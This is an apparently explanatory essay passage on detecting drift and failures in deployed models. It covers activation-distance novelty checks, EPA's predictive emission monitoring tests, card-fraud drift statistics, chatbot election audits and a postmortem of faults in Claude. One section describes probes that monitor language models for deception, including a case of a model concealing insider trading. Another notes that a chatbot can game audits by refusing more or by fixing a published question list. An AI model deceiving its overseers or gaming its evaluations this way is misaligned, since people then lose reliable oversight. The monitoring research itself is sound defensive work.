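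It is hard to decide what counts as unfamiliar when the training data include much of what people have written, because almost any request resembles something in them. For example, a company may ask a model to reconcile two spreadsheets that use the company's private codes. The request contains only ordinary words, but nobody has published an example of that task. Another customer may ask about a tax rule that changed last week, when the training data contain thousands of similar questions, all with the old answer. Most operators can't inspect the training data to check for either problem.

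Organisations that use a model can compare new inputs with the cases on which they tested it, which are a more useful standard than the training data. An insurer that has tested a model on 5,000 letters can check whether each new letter resembles those 5,000. If the model made no errors in the test, the 3/n rule limits its failure rate only for letters like those tested, so the insurer can use this check to detect when other kinds of letter start to arrive. A person can handle any letter that looks too different, even if the model would probably have handled it well.

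To make the comparison, the insurer can use the model's activations, the numbers that its hidden elements produce while it reads a letter. A common measure is the distance from the average tested letter, adjusted for how much the activations normally vary:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)

h is the list of activations for the new letter, μ is the average list for the tested letters, and S records how the activations vary and how they vary together. Ren and colleagues detected unfamiliar inputs far more reliably with a distance of this kind than with the probability of the text.

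Having many dimensions is a problem here too, because with 4,096 activations S has about 8.4 million separate entries, and 5,000 letters are too few to estimate them well. If the insurer first compresses the activations to 50 numbers, S has only 1,275 entries. But the compression may discard the feature that makes a new letter different, so the insurer should test the check on letters it knows to be unusual.

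Checking the activations takes little extra computation because the model has already produced them. *SAFE-NID* (2025) reports that a related safeguard, used on a deep network that inspects internet traffic, adds only a small fraction to the network's running time. The safeguard is meant to detect previously unknown attacks and changes in ordinary traffic. Internet traffic is a much narrower subject than conversation, so the result doesn't show that the safeguard would work on a general chatbot.

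### Monitors that look for a known danger

Developers of language models also use activations in another way. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a particular kind of behaviour or request. The simplest probe is a weighted sum passed through a curve, much like a single element of a 1990s network:

P(danger) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

h is again the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. A distance score flags anything unlike the tested cases, while a probe flags whatever resembles its examples of danger. The probe is therefore more useful against a danger that developers can describe in advance, and may miss one they haven't thought of.

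In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They trained the probes on simple examples and tested them on more realistic ones, such as the model concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

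Their caution makes sense if deception is rare. If a service handled a million conversations a day and 100 contained deception, the probe would catch at least 95 of those but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Only about one in 100 flagged conversations would contain deception.

Probes use little enough computation to serve as a first filter, with a slower and more accurate monitor checking what they flag. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes for detecting high-stakes conversations performed about as well as medium-sized language models at the same task, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. The second monitor can remove many of the false alarms, but it cannot catch dangerous conversations that the probe misses.

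A probe has its own training data, so, like the main model, it can receive inputs unlike that data. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short inputs did poorly on long ones. New designs did better on long inputs, but the probes also needed more varied training data to handle other changes. An operator who starts accepting longer documents therefore has to retest both the model and the probe.

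## Checking a running network against an independent measurement

If a worn burner increased emissions but the plant's sensor readings stayed the same, neither a confidence score nor a novelty check would reveal the increase. Someone has to take a reference measurement, which means measuring the chimney gas with a trusted instrument and without the network. Each measurement costs money, so the plant and its regulator have to decide how often to take one, how closely the network's output must match it, and what happens if it doesn't.

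### A network in place of a gas analyser

Many US plants with emission limits had to run a gas analyser on the chimney all year. Pavilion's patent, *Virtual continuous emission monitoring system with sensor validation*, describes these analysers as expensive and difficult to maintain and calibrate. Predictive emission monitoring replaces the analyser with a model that estimates emissions of pollutants such as nitrogen oxides from readings the plant already records, including fuel flow, air flow, temperatures and pressures.

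To build one, engineers connected a temporary analyser and ran the plant across its expected range, typically for three to five days. They trained the network on the paired readings and then removed the analyser. After that, the network received no new labels unless somebody brought an analyser back.

*Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (Reinermann and Keeler, 1995) reports that the first official requirements for such a system came in a permit Arkansas issued to the chemical company Arkansas Eastman. The state adapted them from the federal rules for gas analysers. EPA then published its own guidance, which survives in a web copy, *Example Specifications and Test Procedures for Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (2020). A binding rule, Performance Specification 16, followed in 2009, and eCFR, the online federal code, still listed it in August 2026.

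| | Earlier guidance | Performance Specification 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy limit | 20% of the measured average, or 10% of the emission limit if that is greater | 10% above 100 parts per million (ppm), 20% from 10 to 100 ppm, within 2 ppm below that |
| Runs in the first test | 9 | 9 or 27, depending on the use |
| Later tests | No fixed schedule | Every quarter and every year |
| Check for failed sensors | Hourly | Daily |
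| Estimates in place of failed sensors | Allowed after a test | Allowed only with EPA's prior approval |

The rule applies to any kind of model, and if a model was fitted to data, its owner must also make the training data available. Neural networks were common in the 1990s products, but they competed with other kinds of model. When Dow Chemical set out to replace a vendor's system in 2004, it decided that building its own would be much cheaper, according to *Successful Industrial Application of Robust Inferential Sensors for NOx Emissions Monitoring*. It chose equations found by an automated search because they had done better than a linear method.

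### The accuracy test

EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) requires the owner to finish training the network before the test begins. Testers then measure the chimney gas while the network makes its estimates, with each run usually lasting at least 21 minutes. They do this at low load (no more than half the maximum), medium load, and high load (at least 80% of the maximum). A plant needs three runs at each level if it only has to report when it exceeds a limit, and nine if it uses the network to prove continual compliance.

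The test result is called the relative accuracy, although a lower figure is better:

RA = (|d̄| + cc) / (average reference measurement) × 100%

cc = t × S / √n

Here d̄ is the average difference between the reference measurement and the network's estimate, S is the standard deviation of those differences, n is the number of runs, and t comes from a statistical table (2.306 for nine runs). The term cc allows for the chance that an average over a few runs makes the network look more accurate than it is.

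The following readings, in ppm, are invented. They represent nine runs at medium load:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 148 | 155 | 141 | 152 | 160 | 145 | 150 | 154 | 145 |
| Network | 142 | 145 | 139 | 144 | 148 | 141 | 143 | 145 | 140 |
| Difference | 6 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

The reference measurements average 150 and the differences average 7. The standard deviation of the differences is 3.12, so cc is 2.306 × 3.12 / 3, or 2.4. The relative accuracy is (7 + 2.4) / 150, or 6.3%, which is within the 10% limit, so the network passes.

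The network could not have passed by making large errors that cancelled out. If it had read 30 ppm too low in five runs and 30 ppm too high in four, the average difference would have been only 3.3 ppm, but the confidence coefficient (cc) would have been 24.3 ppm and the relative accuracy 18%.

A network used for continual compliance must also undergo three statistical tests. One checks for bias. The invented network reads low in every run, and its average difference of 7 is greater than cc, so the plant must multiply all future estimates by 1 + 7/143, or 1.049. A network that reads too high is not corrected, so it continues to overstate the plant's emissions. Another test compares how much the two sets of readings vary.

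The third test requires a correlation of at least 0.8 between the estimates and the measurements across all loads. If a boiler's emissions hardly change with load, a program that always gave the same figure could pass the accuracy test at all three levels, and only the correlation test would expose it. But EPA waives the correlation test for a process that can't be varied enough to produce a meaningful correlation, which is where such a program would do well. The waiver lapses if a later yearly test finds that the measured emissions vary by more than 30%.

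The formula also allows a larger percentage error when emissions are low. If average emissions are below half the legal limit, the error is divided by the limit instead of the average measurement. With a limit of 400 ppm, the invented plant could pass with a combined error of 40 ppm, or 27% of what it really emits. This is reasonable for finding out whether the plant is breaking the law, but it makes the network's "10%" a poor guide to the total amount of pollution.

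Vendors and plant owners objected to the 10% limit because gas analysers used for the same purpose had to meet only 20%. EPA replied that the 20% limit reflected the analysers of the 1970s, and that most predictive systems already installed could meet 10% repeatedly. But it accepted that the reference measurement's own error matters more at low concentrations, and relaxed the limits there.

### Audits, permitted ranges and changes to the plant

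The earlier guidance stated that it was not designed to judge a system over an extended period. Under Performance Specification 16, a plant repeats the comparison every quarter. Three of the year's four comparisons are short audits, each with at least three half-hour measurements, which may be made with a cheaper portable analyser. The fourth is a yearly test with at least nine full runs. After a year without a failure, a single mid-year audit can replace the three short ones.

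Some commenters on the draft wanted the quarterly audits removed, and one argued that predictive systems were inherently reliable. EPA replied that nobody had presented data to support this, and that performance depended on things that change over time. It kept at least one mid-year audit even for plants with a good record, to prevent long malfunctions. A burner that malfunctions the day after an audit can therefore distort the figures for about three months, or six at a plant whose good record qualifies it for fewer audits.

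A more serious objection was that the portable analysers can't confirm that a network is accurate to within 10% if they are accurate only to within 20% themselves, as one commenter believed. EPA cited a study in which portable analysers gave results comparable to the standard methods, but the study covered two gas-fired sources with low concentrations. Plants may use the full reference method instead, at greater cost.

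The yearly test covers only the plant's normal load, so an error that appears only at low load could go unnoticed for years after certification.

Between audits, the rule relies on an operating envelope, the permitted minimum and maximum for every input. The software must alert the operator when an input leaves its range, and the plant can't use the resulting estimates to prove compliance. An owner who can't support the ranges with data from the network's development may use the network only within the ranges seen during certification. Each fuel that affects the estimates also needs its own accuracy test, unless training already covered that fuel.

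These are range checks, so they have the weakness that Paven pointed out, and they examine only one input at a time. High fuel flow and low air flow may each be within range even if the training data never included them together. But the envelope has an advantage over most novelty checks, because an owner who ignores it loses usable data.

Under the rule, the owner must prove the system again from the beginning after a failed quarterly or yearly test, or after a change that could significantly alter emissions, such as turbine ageing, new emission controls or a new way of running the process. The owner has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to do this, whichever ends sooner. If an important sensor is replaced and the new one reads differently, the system needs a new full accuracy test. The rule does not prescribe when to retrain the network. Whether to retrain it, repair the plant or buy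 a gas analyser is a separate decision, for which other industries had their own rules.

### When an input sensor fails

A network that estimates emissions from a dozen sensors is only as good as those sensors. Pavilion's patent adds a second network, trained to reproduce all the sensor readings after squeezing them through a small hidden layer. Pomerleau used the same idea to test whether ALVINN recognised a road, but here the software compares the copy with the original one sensor at a time:

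1. The network estimates every sensor's reading from the whole set.
2. The software compares each estimate with the actual reading and with a threshold for that sensor.
3. If any differences exceed their thresholds, it replaces the reading with the largest error by its estimate and raises an alarm.
4. It runs the network again, since one bad reading also distorts the estimates for the others, and repeats the steps until every remaining reading passes.

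The emissions network then receives the corrected set. Plants wanted this because regulators, according to the patent, assumed that a plant was polluting at its maximum if its analyser was out of service for more than 10% of the time. An EPA training slide credits Pavilion's sensor validation with keeping predictive systems running for the required 95% of the time.

The software can't tell a broken sensor from a real change that only one sensor detects. Suppose a firebox thermometer climbs from 1,100 to 1,400 degrees while the fuel, air and steam readings stay the same. If the thermometer has failed, replacing its reading with 1,100 is correct. If the flame has shifted and the firebox really is hotter, the plant is probably producing more nitrogen oxides, and the software has discarded the only reading that showed the change. The emissions estimate stays normal, and nobody will discover any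 increase until the next audit unless an engineer responds to the alarm by checking the thermometer.

A related technique, data reconciliation, adjusts all the readings by the smallest amounts that make them obey physical laws. Stanley (1993), in *Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis Based on Model Errors or Data Reconciliation*, describes six flow meters along one pipe, which should all agree. If the third reads 112 and the other five read 100, reconciliation sets all six to 102, so they are consistent but all slightly wrong. Stanley calls this smearing and warns that simple limit checks may then miss the problem.

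His remedy was to look at the disagreements before correcting anything. A meter that reads too high disagrees with the meters on both sides of it, whereas a leak produces a disagreement at only one point along the pipe. Engineers who know the physics this well can use the pattern to tell a bad sensor from a real fault. In a simulated pipe system, Stanley trained some networks on the raw readings and others on the adjustments made by reconciliation, but none on the disagreements themselves. The best networks with raw readings misclassified fewer than 1% of cases. Those with adjustments never got below about 4%, although they did better than the others when the sensor errors were large compared with normal noise. He simulated only sensors that read too high or too low, so the results don't show how well either kind of network would recognise a leak.

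EPA's earlier guidance included a good test of sensor validation, similar to planting known smears in a laboratory's work. Testers falsified each sensor's reading to just short of the point where the software would declare the sensor failed, and recorded how far the emissions estimate moved. This measured how much error an undetected drift could cause. They then pushed the reading past that point, so that the software substituted its own estimate, and measured again. They repeated both steps with combinations of sensors. In every case the emissions estimate had to stay within 20% of the legal limit.

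Performance Specification 16 made a test of the sensor alerts optional and instead required EPA's permission for substitute readings. Requiring permission gives the regulator more control, but the older test produced better evidence. However, that test could not show whether the software mistook real changes in the plant for broken sensors, because the testers falsified readings while the plant ran normally.

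### Results in service

The little published evidence on audits is favourable. A paper mill in Evadale, Texas, installed a neural-network system on a boiler in October 1995. *Predictive Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS) for a Paper Mill Power Boiler* (1997) reports that by 1997 the system had passed its first accuracy test and been through three recertifications, with the latest results well within the limits. These results are better evidence than a test on held-out data from the same few days as the training data, because the mill had up to two years to change.

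In 2009 EPA reported that the "vast majority" of the installed systems for which it had data could meet the new limits. Some presumably could not, but in its explanation of the rule EPA doesn't name them, describe what went wrong, or say whether those plants retrained their networks, repaired their sensors or went back to gas analysers. The data covered systems that plants had chosen to install and keep, so the figures probably look better than they would for all the systems that had been tried.

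The specification makes the owner responsible for the tests. The owner knows when they are due, so can calibrate every sensor the week before, and can discard up to three runs if enough remain. But the owner can't choose the method or the pass mark, and must include the discarded runs in the report. The tests' independence comes more from the reference instrument and the fixed procedure than from the person who carries them out.

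### Auditing chatbots on voting rules

Voting rules are one of the few subjects on which outsiders can check chatbots in much the same way, because election officials publish the right answers. They are also a hard subject because, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains, deadlines and procedures differ between states and even between precincts, and change with every election. Nevada has allowed registration on election day since 2019, but PBS reported that in a January 2024 test, four out of five chatbots wrongly said voters could not register in the final weeks before an election. This is concept drift caused by a change in the law.

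The largest recent audit covered seven chatbots and AI search services before the November 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the audit. The researchers copied their questions word for word from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

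Unlike a chimney, whose gas all comes out of the same place, a chatbot can have several versions, and an auditor has to choose which to test. The answers can depend on the instructions, search tools and safeguards that the developer adds to each version. Researchers often prefer developer interfaces, which are meant for other companies' software, because they can send thousands of questions through them automatically. The researchers who ran the January 2024 test used these interfaces, and acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the answers don't always match those on the chatbot's website.

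An auditor can measure the difference by sending a random sample of the questions through both the developer interface and the website, then publishing the two error rates. About 180 questions through each would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of one in three on the developer interface from one in five on the website.

The product may also change during the audit. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would begin answering questions about polling places and identification later that month. The October error rate may therefore not describe the service voters had on election day. EPA's rule requires a new test after a significant change, but a chatbot's developer can make such changes far more often than a plant replaces its burners.

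Without a common method, the audits also can't show whether chatbots are improving, whereas plants that report relative accuracy at least use the same formula. In May 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. In September *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of voting answers in another study were incomplete or outdated. October's lower figure of 13.9% doesn't establish progress, because the studies asked different questions, differed in what they counted as a mistake, and did not all cover the same chatbots.

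A fixed method would have to count refusals as well as errors, since a chatbot can lower its error rate by answering less often. Gardner reports that the services gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. The method would also need new questions for each audit, drawn from a large pool, because a developer could correct the answers to a published list without improving anything else. Plants cannot pass their tests this way, although they can prepare for the day of the test.

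The bigger difference is that a chatbot can't fail the test in the way a plant can, because no regulator has set an acceptable error rate for voting answers. Audits can still have some effect. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits its own research with substantially improving Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, though poor access to data limited its tests of other chatbots. But a developer can also ignore a bad result and leave the service running unchanged. A plant that leaves its tested range can no longer use its estimates to prove compliance, but no similar rule stops a chatbot tested only on registration deadlines in English from answering questions about postal ballots in Spanish.

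## Detecting drift when the true answers arrive late

Plant operators who doubt an emissions estimate can check it with a gas analyser the same day, but banks have no such instrument for card payments and may wait weeks for cardholders to complain. Banks therefore had to look for signs of drift in the data they already had, and to be careful about drawing conclusions from the first complaints.

### How Falcon judged a payment

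According to Gopinathan and colleagues, the network in the patented design behind Falcon compared a customer's latest activity with the customer's usual habits. Its inputs covered the current day, the past seven days and a profile built over about six months, with figures such as average monthly spending and the usual number of Sunday purchases.

To keep an average in the profile up to date, the software mixed in the latest month:

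new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest value

For an established account, α was 1/6. If a customer who normally spends $600 a month spends $1,800 one month, the average rises to $800. Old habits fade slowly, because values from six or more months back still make up about a third of the average.

The profiles handled one kind of drift without retraining. If a customer started to travel for work, the profile gradually adjusted and the trips stopped looking unusual. But the profiles could not adjust to changes in how thieves behaved, because the network's weights determined what a sudden run of small purchases implied about fraud, and those weights stayed fixed.

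Accounts that scored above the cutoff went to a fraud analyst, whose screens showed the main reasons for the score, the customer's recent purchases, and a phone number with the best time to call. The analyst then logged the action the bank had taken. The real-time version of the design let the bank block a payment before authorising it. The cheaper batch version scored the day's payments overnight, so the bank could only stop later ones.

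The score was better at ranking accounts than at giving the chance of fraud. HNC trained the network on about ten honest accounts for every fraudulent one, a much higher share of fraud than a bank normally sees. If the real rate is one in 1,000, the correction that Questar's developers left out turns a score of 50% into a real chance of about 1%. If the fraud rate then doubles, the same score means about 2%, even though the network hasn't changed.

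The design could also hide a broken data feed. When an input was missing, the software filled in its average from the training data. The software had already rescaled every input so that this average was zero, and zero times any weight is zero, so the missing input dropped out of the calculation. This is sensible for one incomplete record, but if the feed that reports declined payments failed for every customer, the network would keep producing plausible scores without that information. An operator can catch this by counting each input's missing values every day, before the software replaces them.

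### Labels that come late or not at all

The performance monitor in HNC's design tracked the share of frauds caught and the rate of false positives. If performance fell below a set level, the software either warned the operator or built a new model automatically. The patent doesn't specify how long to wait for complaints before measuring performance, and the measurement depends heavily on the length of that wait.

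Suppose thieves use 1,000 cards in March and the network flags 600 of them. Analysts phone those customers, so the bank confirms these frauds within days. The bank learns of the other 400 only when customers notice them on their statements and complain, and after two weeks 100 customers have done so. The bank now knows of 700 frauds, of which the network caught 600, or 86%. Once all the complaints are in, that share will fall to 60%.

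The bank can still use the early figure if it compares it with figures from earlier months taken after the same delay. Suppose the figure for earlier months was also about 86% after two weeks. In April the network catches only 400 frauds out of 1,000, and customers report a quarter of the 600 missed frauds within two weeks. The early figure is 400 out of 550, or 73%, and the drop from 86% is a real warning that the network is catching a smaller share of frauds. The comparison is misleading if customers start to complain sooner or later than before, for example because the bank has moved its statements online.

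Blocking payments leads to a worse problem, because a blocked payment may never get a label. An honest customer may just use another card, while a thief throws the stolen card away. In both cases the bank sees only that nobody tried again. If it counts every blocked payment as fraud, the network will seem to have no false positives. If it leaves them all out of the training data, the next network will have no examples of the payments that the current one scores as most suspicious.

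One remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments that the network would have blocked and wait for complaints. For example, a bank that blocks 30,000 payments a month could release 1% of them. If 30 of those 300 turn out to be fraudulent, probably about 10% of the blocked payments were fraud, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 14%. The rest, probably about 90%, came from honest customers. The test costs the bank the money lost to the 30 frauds. It could reduce that cost by releasing only small payments, but then it would learn nothing about the large ones.

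Even a complaint can be a wrong label. Gopinathan and colleagues mention customers who falsely deny having made a purchase. A network trained on such claims would learn to treat some normal spending as fraud.

### Testing on the months after training

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, Ghosh and Reilly (1994) tested a network on all account activity from the two months after its training data ended. The network found roughly ten times as many fraudulent accounts as fraud-detection rules did, with about a twentieth of the false positives. Mellon Bank then used the system on its own cards.

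Data from later months was a harder and more useful test than a held-out random sample. A random sample comes from the same months as the training cases, so the network has already seen the tricks that thieves were using. Later months include whatever thieves changed in the meantime. They also include all the honest activity, so the false positives are close to what analysts would face at work.

A two-month result doesn't show how the network would do after a year. A bank with enough old data can find out by training a network on the first six months and testing it separately on each month that follows. If the network catches 70% of frauds in the first month, 66% in the third and 55% in the sixth, the bank knows roughly how fast this kind of network goes out of date. The bank must leave out the most recent months because complaints about fraud in those months are still arriving.

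Citigroup's network was part of a system called Fraud Early Warning. In *Building neural networks*, the network's builder thanks a colleague, Margaret Trench, for handling sensitive questions about public relations, internal compliance and outside regulation. Banks needed evidence that would persuade non-engineers, and results from later months are easy to explain to them.

### The population stability index

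Lenders often wait even longer than card companies for their labels. A borrower usually counts as in default after missing three payments in 12 months, so a bank may need a year to check a prediction. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks therefore check whether today's customers still resemble those used to build the model. Most of these models are simple scoring formulas, but the same check works for a neural network.

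The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides scores, or the values of one input, into bands, and compares the share of cases in each band now with the share in the training data:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In this invented example, the high-score band first grows by half and then doubles:

| Score band | Training share | First change | Adds to PSI | Second change | Adds to PSI |
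|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 30% | 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.06 | | 0.24 |

By custom, an index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. The second change above, in which twice as many customers get high scores, gives an index just below 0.25.

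Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to an example that Lewis gave in 1994. Lewis did not tie them to any particular size of shift or account for chance variation. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, similarly complains that banks use the cut-offs without knowing how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

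Chance matters most in small samples. If nothing has changed, the index still averages about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bands and n the number of new cases. With 10 bands and 50 cases, that is already 0.18. Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the index would reach 0.25 and so call for a rebuild:

| New cases | No change, 5 bands | No change, 10 bands | True index 0.1, 5 bands | True index 0.1, 10 bands |
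|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The false alarms in the top row are a serious fault. The researchers also object that with 500 cases, a moderate shift almost never raises the index enough to trigger a rebuild. This objection is less convincing, because a true index of 0.1 is well below 0.25, and under the customary rule it warrants only an investigation.

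An ordinary significance test would fail in the opposite way. With 10 bands and a million cases, an index of 0.00002 is statistically significant, and no bank should investigate a change that small. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank decide how large a shift it can tolerate in any one band, such as 5 percentage points, and then test whether the real shift is larger. The bank still has to make a judgement, but in terms a manager can understand.

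Card networks have so many cases that random variation is rarely a problem. Their main difficulty is that fraud is rare. Suppose 0.1% of payments normally fall in the highest score band, and a new fraud scheme triples this to 0.3%. The index is then only 0.002, because nearly all payments still score as they did before. To notice such a scheme, an operator should separately track the share of payments in the highest band.

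The index also can't show why customers look different. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for its marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. And if a change in one input raises scores while a change in another lowers them, the average score may stay the same, so the bank should calculate the index for each input as well as for the score.

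The index also misses concept drift, for example when thieves learn to imitate a customer's normal shopping.

### Adding up small changes

Performance often declines a little at a time. A monitor that checks each week separately may never raise an alarm, because no single week is bad enough. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from one reading to the next. His method is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

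S(now) = max(0, S(before) + z − k)

Here z is how far the latest reading lies above normal, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Good weeks lower the sum S, but never below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay a later alarm. The operator investigates when S passes a limit h.

SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a guide to statistical software, uses defaults of k = 0.5 and h = 5. The allowance, k, should be half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

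Take a bank that confirms about 400 frauds a week and whose network normally misses 20% of them. The weekly figure then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. From week 4, the network starts to do slightly worse:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 21% | 19% | 20% | 23% | 22% | 24% | 23% | 24% |
| z | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
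| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The sum passes 5 in week 8. A simpler rule that required a single week to reach three standard deviations, or 26%, would have raised no alarm.

The operator can choose the limit by comparing average run lengths. As the software company SAS explains, the average run length is the expected number of readings before an alarm, and it should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a change. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a false alarm comes about once in 930 readings, and the method detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 10. Lowering h to 4 shortens detection to about 8 readings but increases false alarms to about one in 335.

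For one weekly figure, 930 readings take nearly 18 years. But a bank might want to watch 200 combinations of region and shop type separately. It would then get a false alarm about every five weeks with h = 5, and about every 12 days with h = 4. Both estimates assume that the readings are independent, but they may not be, because events such as Christmas shopping affect many regions at once.

After a repair or a change of model, the operator may want a more sensitive check for a while. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes a version of the chart that starts the sum at a positive value instead of zero. The chart then reacts faster if the process is still faulty, and the rate of false alarms changes little if the process is not.

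CUSUM can't make up for late labels. If the bank waits six weeks for complaints before it counts the missed frauds, the alarm for week 8 arrives in week 14. The bank can get an earlier warning by also running CUSUM on figures available the same day, such as the share of accounts flagged or inputs missing. An alarm on those figures shows that something has changed, and the later complaints show whether the network has become worse.

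### Watching the error rate case by case

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), proposed a method that updates after every labelled case. After i cases, the software calculates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation:

s = √(p × (1 − p) / i)

The software stores the error rate p and its standard deviation s from the point where p + s was lowest. When p + s later reaches the stored p plus 2 times the stored s, the software issues a warning. When p + s reaches the stored p plus 3 times the stored s, the software declares drift and trains a new model on the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the software treats the warning as a false alarm.

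For example, suppose a network has made 100 errors in its first 1,000 cases, and this is its best point so far. Then p is 10% and s is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the error rate then doubles to 20% and the errors are evenly spaced, the software gives the warning after about 106 more cases and declares drift after about 239.

A long record of good performance slows the method down. If the network had made 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases before the same change, the software would need about 640 more cases to detect drift, because the new errors would be averaged with many more earlier results. CUSUM avoids this by resetting its sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

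The false-alarm rate is also hard to know in advance. Gama and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence, but those figures apply to a single check. The software checks after every case and compares the result with the lowest error rate so far, which may be low partly by chance, so over a long run it will raise more false alarms than the percentages suggest. An operator can estimate the real rate by running the method on old data from a period when nothing changed.

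The researchers tested the method with a neural network on eight artificial problems. On one with a sudden change, it reduced the final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. On the only problem with gradual change, it hardly helped, reducing the error rate from 23.3% to 22.5%. The sudden changes were also extreme, reversing every correct answer in six of the eight problems.

A more realistic test, on Australian electricity prices, used a decision tree instead of a neural network. With drift detection, the tree got 10.4% of its predictions for the last day wrong, compared with 18.7% when trained on all the old data and 12.5% when trained on the last year. The method raised no false alarms on census data collected at a single time, where no drift was expected.

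A card company would have to change the method before using it. Gama and colleagues assume that the right answer arrives straight after each prediction, but the company's labels arrive weeks late and mostly from customers who complain. The overall error rate is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a network that misses every fraud and never flags an honest payment has an error rate of 0.1%. The company would have to run the method on confirmed frauds only, counting each missed fraud as an error. The roughly 133 cases between the warning and the alarm in the example would be far too few to train a new network like Falcon.

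### Three faults in Claude

Most answers from a language model are never labeled right or wrong. A user who receives a poor answer may rephrase the question, give up or not notice. Programmers may find a mistake in generated code only weeks later. A refused request is like a blocked payment in that the developer seldom learns whether the user had a harmless purpose. Developers therefore rely on test questions with known answers, but these tests can miss a lot, as Anthropic found in 2025.

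Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults, none of them caused by new training, that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

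The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or to make obvious syntax errors in code. The third came from a change to the code that chooses each next token. Engineers had removed an older workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed a compiler fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token from the choices. The same request could work once and fail the next time.

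Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It admits that its evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also relied too much on noisy tests. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, whereas HNC's analysts could look through six months of a customer's purchases.

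The first fault was hard to detect. Suppose Anthropic had put 500 new test questions through the live service every day, and that Claude got 80% right on the correct servers and 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average score would fall by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone would move it by about 1.8 points. No practical monitor would detect that drop. With 16% affected all day, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which a single day's test could still miss. A CUSUM with the usual settings would detect it after about five days.

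Users noticed sooner, and in *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped engineers find the first two faults they resolved. But complaints were also hard to interpret. The early ones looked like normal variation in feedback, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected the rise with that day's routine change. A dated list of every change, kept next to a chart of complaints, would have made the connection easier to see.

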